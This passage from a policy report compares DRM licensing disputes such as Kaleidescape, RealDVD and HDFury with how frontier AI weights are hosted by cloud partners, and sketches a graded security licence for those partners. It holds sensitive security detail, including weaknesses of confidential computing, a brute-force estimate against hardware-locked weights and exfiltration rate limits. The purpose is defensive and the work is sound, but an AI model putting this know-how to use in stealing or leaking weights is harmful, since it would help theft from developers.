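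The trial court accepted Kaleidescape's main defence in March 2007, so the company could keep selling its systems. California's Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 12 August 2009. According to FindLaw's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc., No. H031631* (2009), the judges held that undisputed evidence showed that the document was one of the specifications DVD CCA had supplied under the agreement, so Kaleidescape had to follow it.

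After nearly five years, the courts had decided only which documents belonged to the contract. The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Kaleidescape had broken the rules and whether to order a permanent injunction. In March 2012, more than seven years after DVD CCA sued, the trial court found a breach and prohibited the company from selling or supporting the products, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s copy of the Wikipedia article *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc*. The two sides apparently settled in 2014.

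DVD CCA could probably have avoided much of the delay by drafting the licence more carefully. It understandably withheld the General Specifications until a company had signed, because they contained confidential technical details. But the licence could have listed the document by title and briefly summarised any rule that would decide whether a product was allowed at all. Disclosing the requirement to keep the disc in the drive, for example, would not have revealed any cryptographic secrets.

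### RealNetworks: a deliberate copy of a disputed product

Kaleidescape's trial court victory in March 2007 encouraged RealNetworks, a Seattle maker of media software, to begin work on its own DVD-copying product. RealNetworks treated the Kaleidescape system as a "blueprint" and took a CSS licence in August 2007 for about $30,000.

The result was RealDVD, a Windows program that saved a DVD to the computer's hard drive and later played it without the disc. It cost $29.99, and customers could use the copies on up to four more computers for $19.99 each. RealNetworks added its own encryption to each copy, which Patel accepted was far stronger than CSS. The terms of use allowed customers to copy only discs they owned, but the program could not check ownership.

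RealNetworks launched RealDVD on 30 September 2008. The same day, it asked a federal court to declare the program lawful, and several studios sued to stop it. On 3 October the court ordered RealNetworks to take RealDVD off the market temporarily. After five days of hearings in April and May 2009, Judge Patel granted a preliminary injunction, which DVD CCA's *News Archive* dates to 11 August. RealDVD was on sale for only about three days of the more than ten months the judge took to reach a reasoned decision.

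Both sides agreed that RealDVD followed the CSS procedure when it first read a disc. In normal playback, the drive stays locked until the player proves it is authorised, and the data travels to the player encrypted. RealDVD skipped these steps when it played a saved copy. RealNetworks argued that a licensee had to follow them only once. Patel rejected that reading because it would let a licensee do almost anything with a film after opening it correctly the first time. The stronger encryption did not help RealNetworks because the licence required CSS, not a substitute of the licensee's choice.

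Patel also found that the studios were likely to win under the DMCA. No court had previously ruled on whether a CSS licensee could be liable for circumventing CSS, and she remarked that perhaps "no licensee has been so bold as Real". Having lawful access to the keys did not excuse RealNetworks, because it used them for something the licence did not allow. Although DeCSS had been public for a decade, in her view CSS still controlled access for the average consumer, which was enough for the statute.

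RealNetworks knew it was taking a risk. In an internal email in November 2007, its senior vice president Phillip Barrett dismissed the idea that Kaleidescape had permission to copy discs to a hard drive, writing, "There is no license for that." RealNetworks' engineers also spent over a year making one version of the product handle the extra copy protection that studios put on some discs, which Patel saw as deliberate circumvention.

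But Barrett added that the licence had failed to require the disc to be in the drive, much as Kaleidescape had argued in court. RealNetworks' chief executive, Robert Glaser, testified that he had thought Kaleidescape's product legal, and the company openly asked a judge to rule on its own product. RealNetworks therefore acted deliberately but not secretly. It was also less clear before August 2009 than it looks now when a bold reading of the contract became a breach, because the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling that had inspired RealDVD only one day after Patel issued her injunction.

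### HDCP: converters from outside the licence

If an HDCP chip reaches an unlicensed company despite the required checks on buyers, that company can build a device that accepts protected video and passes it on with weaker protection or none. The licensor cannot enforce its robustness rules against a company that never agreed to them.

LegendSky, a Chinese manufacturer, sold a range of such devices under the name HDFury. The first units shipped from China in early November 2015, a few days before the first pirated 4K copies appeared online, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”*. The timing alone does not prove that anyone used an HDFury device to make those copies. By early January 2016, Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection, an Intel subsidiary, had sued LegendSky. Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection*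 (2016) linked the suit to the industry's alarm over copied Amazon and Netflix streams.

The title of Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* against LegendSky lists violations of the DMCA and the Lanham Act, the US statute on trademarks and false advertising, but not breach of contract. The false-advertising claim concerned LegendSky's alleged statements that its devices met HDCP's licence requirements. This choice of claims suggests that the plaintiffs did not regard LegendSky as a licensee they could sue under the agreement.

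LegendSky denied that it removed copy protection. According to TechRaptor, it argued that its device only converted the signal to an older version of HDCP, which it considered lawful. It also brought counterclaims for defamation and monopolisation, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether converting a signal to weaker protection counts as circumvention.

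The source of LegendSky's keys is also unclear. The newer version of HDCP does not depend on the master key that leaked in 2010, so a device that accepts its signals needs working keys from elsewhere. A chip from a licensed supplier is a plausible source, but that is an inference from how HDCP works. Older devices could have used the leaked master key instead. In about 2012, Warner Bros. and Intel's licensing company sued Freedom USA, a retailer's parent company, over HDCP converters. Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* suggested that these products used the leaked key. The plaintiffs sought damages and court orders to ban and seize the products.

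A licensor has a better claim if it can trace a diverted chip back to the licensee that sold it. Under the AACS agreement, a manufacturer that supplies a component containing device keys to the wrong buyer can owe the full $8 million, even if it made the component perfectly, but it does not owe this if it has reported the shipment missing. Law Insider's *Common use of Liability for Violation Clause in Contracts* shows that AACS LA's contracts with authorised resellers use the same two sums, $8 million and $1 million. These rules put pressure on the last company known to have held the chip, which may be easier to find and sue than a device maker abroad.

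### What the suits stopped, and what they came too late for

The Xing, Kaleidescape, RealNetworks and LegendSky cases involved different kinds of breach, and enforcement worked much better for some than for others.

| Kind of breach | Case | Time and result | Too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Xing | No known penalty | The CSS secrets, which spread within weeks |
| Dispute over meaning | Kaleidescape | Over seven years to an injunction | The systems it sold in the meantime |
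| Deliberate departure | RealNetworks | Three days to a temporary order, over ten months to a preliminary injunction | The copies of RealDVD it had already sold |
| Possible diversion | LegendSky | About two months from first shipments to a suit, then a settlement | The devices already shipped |

Courts enforced the rules most effectively against a company that had a product on sale and a business to protect. RealNetworks was well known and announced what RealDVD did, and a court could stop the sales with one order. The order also kept RealNetworks' planned stand-alone player, which used much the same software, off the market. The studios sued on launch day and could rely on a federal statute as well as the contract. DVD CCA's case against Kaleidescape rested on the contract alone, so one unclear document delayed it for years.

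Negligence is the hardest of the four to remedy afterwards. An injunction against Xing could have stopped sales of one weak player, but it could not have undone the damage. The AACS cure clause would work no better, since a manufacturer that stops shipping within 30 days cannot recall a published key. Licensors have to prevent negligence through testing and inspection, and AACS LA gives up some of its leverage there by granting a safe harbour for tested features.

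When chips are diverted into converters, suing one seller leaves the supply of chips and the demand for converters intact. Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016) argued that the damage was already done and predicted many more such devices. Techdirt is a persistent critic of DRM, and it underrates the value of keeping converters off large retailers' shelves. But a court order against LegendSky could not have removed any pirated films from the internet.

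Kaleidescape and RealNetworks advertised the features that got them sued, and LegendSky sold its devices openly. None of these companies is known to have secretly broken its licence for its own benefit. An AI developer would be more concerned about a partner's employee quietly copying the model weights, and these cases offer little evidence on how well contracts deter that. The plaintiffs could also buy and examine the products, whereas a developer might have no product to examine.

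### The manufacturers' side

Manufacturers had good reasons to complain about the CSS licence. DVD CCA did not let applicants negotiate any of its terms, and did not advise them on what the terms meant or whether a planned product would comply. It supplied the detailed specifications only after they had signed. Companies that wanted to build DVD players had no alternative, and Patel accepted that this made the licence a contract of adhesion, a standard contract that the weaker party must take or leave.

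She enforced it anyway, because uniform terms gave every licensee the same rules and RealNetworks had never told DVD CCA that it understood the contract differently. RealNetworks had also kept the General Specifications when it could have returned them. Her reasoning makes the licensee responsible for raising doubts, which is a lot to ask when the licensor refuses to discuss compliance. But a company planning to do something the licensor is already fighting in court can hardly claim surprise.

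Patel's opinion also gives the makeup of DVD CCA's twelve-member board: five directors from film companies, three from consumer electronics companies, three from computer makers and one at large. The manufacturers together could outvote the studios, but a newcomer with an unusual product may have competitors on the board. The contract's statement of purpose was also loose, promising only "reasonable security" for the contents of discs.

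The strongest complaint is that the rules also prevent lawful uses. People who own a DVD may want a backup in case it gets scratched, or want all their films in one place. Patel accepted that storing a personal copy "may well be fair use" for an individual, and refused to treat harm to DVD CCA's business model as a reason to deny that right. But she read the DMCA as barring any company from selling a tool to make such copies. She called what would best serve the public an "excellent" question but held that Congress had already answered it.

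Critics also doubted that banning these products protected much. One, quoted in the Wikipedia copy, thought a product like Kaleidescape's was in most respects no worse than an ordinary computer with free copying software. That is a fair point about determined copiers, who had DeCSS and its successors, but it is weaker for everyone else, because a polished product in a shop would have made copying rented discs easy for people who would never look for a program online. Patel noted that RealDVD put no limit on how many people could copy one disc, so everyone in a dormitory could copy the same DVD.

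HDCP raises a similar problem for owners of older equipment. A new player may not send its best picture to a screen that supports only an older version, even if the owner has paid for both the film and the screen. A converter solves that problem but may also help a pirate record the film. Techdirt saw the newer version mainly as a way to make people replace home cinema equipment that still worked. The licensor can answer that it cannot know what a buyer will connect to the output, but honest customers still have to accept a worse picture or buy more equipment.

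An AI developer with only a few hosting partners would have less excuse for vague or hidden terms than DVD CCA, which dealt with hundreds of licensees. The developer could show partners every security document under a confidentiality agreement before they sign, list each document by title in the contract, and answer questions in writing. A partner could then get a ruling on an unusual plan, such as keeping a second copy of the weights for faster recovery, before acting on it. If the partner went ahead after a refusal, the developer would have a clear record.

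## How frontier weights reach partners today and what binds those partners

OpenAI and Anthropic place frontier weights with cloud companies, and Google installs its Gemini models in customers' own data centres. The contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any contains something like robustness rules. The companies publish who runs the machines, probably because business customers ask who could see their data, but they publish much less about who could copy the model.

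### Who runs the machines

Microsoft has the broadest known rights to another developer's weights. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025, it has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030, but the companies do not count model architecture, weights or inference code (the software that runs a model) as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. An amended agreement announced in April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive but kept the 2032 date (OpenAI, 2026).

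Microsoft also runs the models. According to its documentation, it hosts them in its own Azure environment, separately from any service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. This is partner-administered hosting, but unlike a television maker under DRM, which has no rights in the films its sets decrypt, Microsoft has a licence to the weights it guards. Security terms would therefore mostly have to deal with intruders and disloyal employees. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, which gives Microsoft a strong reason to protect the weights, though an employee who wanted to sell them might not share that interest. Neither announcement sets out how Microsoft must protect them.

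The April amendment also let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering OpenAI models in a limited preview a day later, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had already agreed in summer 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI's weights are therefore probably on at least three cloud companies' machines.

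Anthropic's Claude models reach customers under more than one arrangement. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running other companies' models, AWS administers everything. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into that account. The developer has no access to the account, its logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the machines that run Claude there.

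The arrangement protects customers' privacy, but if somebody at AWS copied a model, the logs most likely to show it would be in an account that Anthropic cannot open. Anthropic would have to rely on AWS to notice and report the theft, unless the secret contract gives Anthropic a right to inspect.

Anthropic has kept more control on Microsoft's cloud. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two options in Microsoft Foundry, the service through which Azure customers buy Claude. In one, Anthropic's own infrastructure processes the prompts. In the other, Azure's processors do, but Microsoft states that Anthropic "operates the inference". The second option looks like developer-administered hosting, although neither company has explained who controls the low-level software on those machines. AWS customers can also buy an Anthropic-operated service, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus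 4.6 and earlier)*.

Less is public about Claude on Google's cloud. A customer wrote in a forum post, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), that Claude runs on Google's own infrastructure there, as it does on Amazon's. The post is weak evidence of who holds the administrator accounts.

Google runs its models in its own cloud, so it needs no outside host for most customers. The exception is Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's software on hardware inside a customer's building. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Google Cloud says the platform manages the infrastructure. NVIDIA, whose processors the platform uses, says it is also available for air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. NVIDIA also says it serves public-sector, healthcare and financial customers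 that could not previously use Gemini.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who operates it | What is public about access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft has a licence to them |
| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon's cloud | AWS | AWS claims to exclude its operators and to check the software |
| Claude on Azure, Azure-hosted option | Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic | Little beyond who operates the model |
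| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Customer's building | Google's managed platform | Vendors claim that the model stays encrypted in memory |

Customers' preferences may push developers towards giving partners more control. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", while OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved because they are native to Azure. A company that already trusts Microsoft with its data would rather not vet a second operator. But Anthropic's arrangement is arguably safer for the weights, because fewer of the partner's staff need access to the running system.

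A few contract terms appear in public documentation. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require Amazon staff to review customers' use of a model as a condition of access, and Amazon doesn't pass the reviewed material to the developer. Anthropic's documentation lists a "verification required" condition for its Mythos models. It also lets Bedrock customers raise their quota to five million input tokens (short pieces of text) a minute without additional approval from Anthropic, which implies that higher quotas do need it. These terms are all compliance rules about who may use a model and how, and none of them covers how hard the model must be to steal.

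### Encrypted weights on a partner's machine

A developer can rely less on a partner's honesty by using confidential computing, which combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with remote attestation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) sketches how this could work for AI models, with the stated aim of letting developers deploy models to cloud companies or customers' own premises without sharing the weights with either.

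The developer encrypts the weights and approves one version of the software that will run them. A key-management service releases the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that attests to running that version. The partner's operating system, and anyone who controls it, should have access only to encrypted data.

Frontier models complicate this because they run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, which are separate from the main processor. The weights have to travel between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to protect them:

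- The accelerator has its own TEE and is the only component that can obtain the key. The main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read.
- Both processors have a TEE. The main processor decrypts the weights in its own, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across.
- The accelerator has no usable protection of its own, so the system attaches it to the main processor's TEE as an extension.

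The first needs the least trust in the partner's machine, because no program outside the accelerator ever handles readable weights. In the second, a flaw in the TEE on either processor could expose the weights.

Large models also need several accelerators. An NVIDIA H100, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic give as an example of an accelerator with built-in support, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them, before counting memory for users' requests. The chips pass parts of the calculation to each other over fast connections. The 2025 paper does not cover the security of those connections, so a developer would have to check it separately for each type of machine.

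The method also does not protect weights elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an unencrypted backup would defeat it. Even if the partner's administrators cannot log in to the machines, they may still control a management system that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure them.

NVIDIA has since published a design for model developers that want to install proprietary models on customers' premises. NVIDIA claims that the developer "retains exclusive control" of its weights and source code. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer defines which software may receive the decryption key, a separate authority checks the evidence and releases the key, and the platform operator runs the hardware, storage and network. The operator should never have the key or readable weights. By default, the authority does not administer the machines.

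Separating control of the servers from control of the key service matters more than any single device. If a partner ran both, a dishonest administrator could approve altered software. HDCP similarly separates the licensor that issues the keys from the manufacturers that build the sets.

NVIDIA's design is meant to stop an administrator from reading memory or a thief from taking unencrypted weights off a disk. NVIDIA acknowledges that it does not protect against faulty inference code inside the TEE, a corrupt administrator of the key service, physical attack or side channels (leaks through timing or power use). In its *Security Model*, the AI developer Cohere lists similar remaining risks for its own encrypted hosting service, including invasive probing of chips. Both companies also accept that an operator can switch the machines off.

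NVIDIA's design does not cover physical attack, which is a serious omission for weights that sit in somebody else's building. The SL3000 rules for PlayReady at least require a chip to make key extraction difficult with professional hardware tools. A developer that relied on NVIDIA's design would need other protection against a technician with laboratory equipment, such as locked enclosures, guards and a rule that nobody works on a machine alone.

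### What the vendors claim about machines in use

AWS makes the most detailed public claims about a service that runs frontier models for customers. Mantle is its newer system for running models on Bedrock. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that no AWS operator can log in to the underlying machines or see customers' prompts, and that the usual remote access tools for administrators are not installed. AWS must sign every software update before the system accepts it.

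AWS makes a narrower claim about weights. It says that the services that handle them are backed by signed measurements from the hardware, but it doesn't say that Anthropic or OpenAI checks those measurements or that either company holds the decryption keys. AWS could be checking its own software against its own approved list. That would still make theft harder for an individual engineer, but AWS as a company could approve a version that copies the weights. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by AWS security chief Amy Herzog, claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" in Mantle but doesn't explain what that protection is.

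AWS's security claims about Mantle may not cover the newest models. Anthropic's documentation lists Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 on the Mantle endpoint, the network address customers use to reach that system. The documentation lists the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as available on Bedrock only through a different endpoint. The two endpoints may share much of their security, but AWS's description of Mantle does not by itself show that they do.

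AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* makes the more general claim that nobody at AWS can log in to its Nitro host machines or read the memory of customers' virtual machines on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify, but that a third party had verified this one.

A developer that rents AWS machines and administers them can do more of the checking itself. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented machines, including those with GPUs. Before then, a customer could configure a machine to lock out its own administrators but couldn't verify that a machine was configured that way. With attestation, the developer can set its key service to refuse any machine without that configuration.

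Google's on-premises installations are closer to the DRM case, because the hardware is in the customer's building. SiliconANGLE reported support for confidential computing on the CPUs and GPUs, along with audit logs and detailed access controls. Dell, which sells servers for the platform, claims that models and data remain encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". If that is right, an administrator at a bank or ministry could run Gemini without being able to copy it.

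These are sellers' descriptions, however, and they don't resolve a problem with air-gapped sites. A machine with no outside connection cannot ask Google for a key each time it starts, so something on the site presumably has to hold the key or decide when to release it. Attackers would then have reason to target that component. Google would also learn of tampering only when somebody visited the site or carried records out.

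### Grading security for weights

Partners and developers have a common vocabulary for describing how much protection a model needs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, grades the security of weights by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

| RAND level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
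| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Microsoft's PlayReady rules grade attackers by their tools and often assume a typical consumer. RAND's scale is based on who the attackers are and how much effort they will make, which suits weights that a foreign intelligence service might want. It also covers the whole system around the weights, including staff and buildings, whereas a DRM security level describes a product. But RAND does not certify anyone, and no licensor enforces the levels. A partner that claims to meet SL3 is vouching for itself, as a PlayReady manufacturer does, but the partner has no contractual checklist to measure the claim against.

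According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when it is available. The weights' encryption key should be generated and kept inside the TEE, auditors should examine the software beforehand to confirm it cannot leak the weights, and the TEE should include protection against physical attack. NVIDIA excludes physical protection from its design, so installing NVIDIA's version would not be enough to bring a partner's site up to SL4.

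For models with dangerous capabilities that need SL4 or above, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff never have direct access. A partner would then receive a file that nobody at the developer had been able to read either. That would help an investigation after a leak, because neither side could plausibly have lost an unencrypted copy.

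Developers also use RAND's scale in their safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends roughly SL2 security for several of its capability thresholds, and roughly SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The framework sets targets for Google but places no duties on customers that host its models.

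Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 addressed partners more directly. It required the company to document how models that needed its third-level security standard would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the clause better illustrates how a developer can word such a duty than what Anthropic now requires. Even in 2024, the clause required only documentation from Anthropic, and whether AWS owed Anthropic anything in return depended on an unpublished contract.

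### The export rule that would have tied storage to security

For a few months in 2025, the US government looked likely to impose conditions of its own. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe. They would have covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave such weights their own control number, 4E091.

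The rule worked somewhat like a DRM licence. Exporters could use exceptions to the licence requirement for approved users or low-risk destinations if they complied with certain security measures (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models in places where the risk of diversion was higher. A data centre's access to valuable material would have depended partly on how well it protected that material, and the government could have punished breaches without proving a loss.

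Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, just before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of the bureau had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS took another eighteen months to formally rescind it. The rescission came with a new rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

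The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists four main parts of the new rule: a control on remote chip access from China and certain other countries, licence requirements for chips going to five named countries, stricter controls on chip manufacturing, and the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. None of them controls weights, so the specific export conditions for storing a frontier model abroad have not been replaced.

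Some of its methods would still be useful to a developer. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in the restricted countries. To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

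The duty also continues after delivery. If a foreign data centre later starts to serve a restricted customer on that scale, it needs authorisation for chips it already has. AACS LA's rules, by contrast, mostly stop applying to players once they leave the factory. A developer could require a partner to seek approval again, as the chip rules do, before it moves the weights, admits a new subcontractor or opens the machines to another customer.

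The legal basis is less secure than that of a contract, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A court might decide that BIS lacked the authority to act without that bill. A partner can hardly dispute a developer's authority to impose terms that the partner accepted by signing a contract.

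### Audits, and a partner that failed

Other 2026 measures, including Illinois' SB 315 and California's AB 1405, concern audits. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help a developer find an assessor, as AACS LA's directory helps a manufacturer find a laboratory. The developer would still need a contractual right to send the assessor into a partner's data centre.

The White House accord of September 2026 is looser, since it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it with President Trump, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amazon and Microsoft, which operate machines that run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, are not among the six. An auditor who examined only the signatories' own systems could therefore miss systems where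 a partner administers the weights.

Auditors and testers are partners too. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, evaluates models for developers and wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic. In a serious failure in 2026, models from more than one developer reached outside companies during tests Irregular ran. The failure concerned access to models and what those models could reach, not leaked weights, and nothing about it suggests that the paper's encryption methods failed.

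Irregular made this mistake even though it was among the most qualified testers a developer could have chosen, and a questionnaire about qualifications would probably have rated it highly. The mistake affected more than one developer because several used the same contractor. Cloud companies carry that risk on a larger scale. AWS runs models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on Bedrock, so a weakness in its shared systems could expose both companies' weights at once. Neither developer can see what protection the other's contract asked for.

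## A graded licence for weight partners: rules, certification and tiers

The contracts between developers and weight partners are secret, but several groups have published ideas that such a contract could include. In *Policy Approaches*, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists "licensing requirements for firms granted access to weights" among possible restrictions, alongside export controls and limits on who may query a model.

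### Published proposals

The closest match to DRM certification comes from a RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It examines seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and payment cards, and outlines three for AI. In the first, Congress could make security standards mandatory for developers of high-risk models. In the second, federal agencies could use only authorised developers. In the third, an industry consortium could certify developers that chose to join, send in outside auditors and publish a registry of certified companies. The report suggests the consortium could grow out of an existing body like the Frontier Model Forum.

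All of these schemes certify developers. They would cover a cloud company that hosts someone else's model only indirectly, for instance when the developer assessed its suppliers. Mitch and colleagues expect the consortium to have the least power over its members, because nothing would compel a developer to join. A developer that licensed its own partners would have more power over them, much as a DRM licensor does, because it controls the weights they want.

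The nearest equivalent to robustness rules is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to withstand top-priority state attacks by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the result. The draft describes a developer's own network with no connection to the outside world, so a partner that sells access to a model over the internet could not follow it as written. Many of its rules would still suit a partner's machines.

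*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, describes two kinds of lock meant to make stolen weights useless away from approved hardware. One of them, a hard lock, scrambles the weights with a fingerprint of the authorised machine, such as the exact number of clock cycles its processor needs for certain operations. This fingerprint has fewer than 20 bits of randomness, or about a million possible values. At the 1.3 seconds per guess that the researchers estimate for a small image model, a thief could try them all in about 16 days. A fingerprint taken from the state of a memory chip at start-up would be far too long to guess, but it needs firmware support that does not yet exist.

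A soft lock changes the training so that the model works well in one configuration and badly in others. The training minimises

L(authorised) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised))²

where L is the model's error, ε is the high error that the developer wants a thief to get, and λ sets how much weight the lock receives. One locked image classifier was right 93 percent of the time in the authorised configuration and about 10 percent of the time otherwise, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. A thief can imitate the authorised configuration, but in a test with a language model this roughly halved the speed.

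Both locks are designed to stop a thief who has the weights but no authorised hardware. They might make a stolen file less valuable, but a partner's administrator works with authorised hardware every day. Both were also tested only on models far smaller than frontier ones.

Irdeto, a DRM company and one of the laboratories that test Widevine devices, sells a product that it says ties a model to particular processors and software versions and limits how long a partner can use it. Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* lists industries such as cars, games and medical devices, which suggests that the company's customers mostly want to protect smaller models.

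The licence sketched below combines robustness rules, certification and tiers for weight partners, which none of these proposals does. It is original to this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

### A rule for decrypted weights

The licence would replace PlayReady's "typical consumer" with a criminal group that attacks over the internet, an administrator employed by the partner, and a state intelligence service. The administrator has the highest privileges on the machines, may have the hardware supplier's confidential tools, and has a legitimate reason to be in the building. The state can do everything the other two can, and can also recruit staff or tamper with equipment before delivery.

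RAND's levels already grade sites by attackers of this kind, so the licence could borrow them. An SL3 site would have to withstand the criminals and the administrator, and an SL4 site would have to withstand ordinary state operations as well. A complete set of rules would be long. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote, puts the number of distinct attack vectors at 38. One rule for an SL4 site is enough to show the form:

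> **Decrypted weights in accelerator memory**
>
> (a) Decrypted weights may exist only inside the accelerator. The accelerator must deny the host computer access to them, and the host must be unable to change this.
>
> (b) No software outside the accelerator, including software the Partner's administrators install, may read the weights, use them without the Developer's authority, or extract them through any sequence of permitted operations.
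>
> (c) Four engineers with the supplier's confidential tools and seven days alone with a running machine must fail to recover any key or more than one thousandth of the weights.
>
> (d) The accelerator must erase keys and weights when it detects tampering, and must reject older firmware that protects them less well.
>
> (e) The accelerator must attest its state to the Developer before it receives a key, and again at the interval the Developer sets for each model.

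Clause (a) follows the SL5 draft, in which data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host can read it. Clause (b) extends the PlayReady rule on content keys to administrators. It also covers Thiergart and colleagues' concern that an intruder might combine several harmless operations into one that leaks data. They suggest that the firmware could accept operations only in an approved order. Clause (d)'s ban on older firmware has a precedent in Microsoft's SL3000 checklist, which prohibits rolling back the update process to a less robust state.

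Clause (c) replaces "only with difficulty" with a test both sides can run. The test is whether the engineers can recover a key or enough of the weights within a week. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a better team would also fail, but it gives the developer much more information than a reviewer's opinion that an attack would be difficult. For an SL3 site, the clause could specify one employee with the same tools and a single shift. An SL2 site, which has to withstand only opportunistic professionals, could rely on locked rooms instead.

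One objection is that no partner could buy hardware that satisfies the rule. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a TEE in the main processor, and commercial chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. Designing new security features into a chip takes years. The developer could not deliver weights to anyone if it insisted on the full rule at once, but the rule would have little effect if every partner received a waiver.

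Microsoft faced a similar problem and added SL3000 as a new grade in April 2015, without requiring every existing product to reach it. A developer could similarly keep the full rule for SL4 and accept an interim version for SL3. The interim version would let the main processor's TEE handle decrypted weights and replace the physical test with locked cages, cameras and a ban on working alone. The SL5 draft has suitable wording for the ban on working alone. It allows only the most thoroughly vetted staff to enter without an escort, always in pairs, and requires the company to screen them again every 13 months.

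This is a reasonable defence against criminals and against a single dishonest administrator. It is weaker against a state, which might recruit both members of a pair, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to prevent that. So on today's chips, SL3 is probably the highest level the licence could accurately certify, and the most sensitive models would have to stay with the developer.

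Another rule in the SL5 draft would transfer less well. It physically limits how fast data can leave the protected machines, so that copying the weights would take too long to be practical. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. At roughly four bytes per token, a small site that generates 10,000 tokens a second needs to send out 40 kilobytes a second, and copying out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 290 days. A large cloud site that generates a million tokens a second needs a limit 100 times as high, which would let the same model out in about three days.

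### Testing the site

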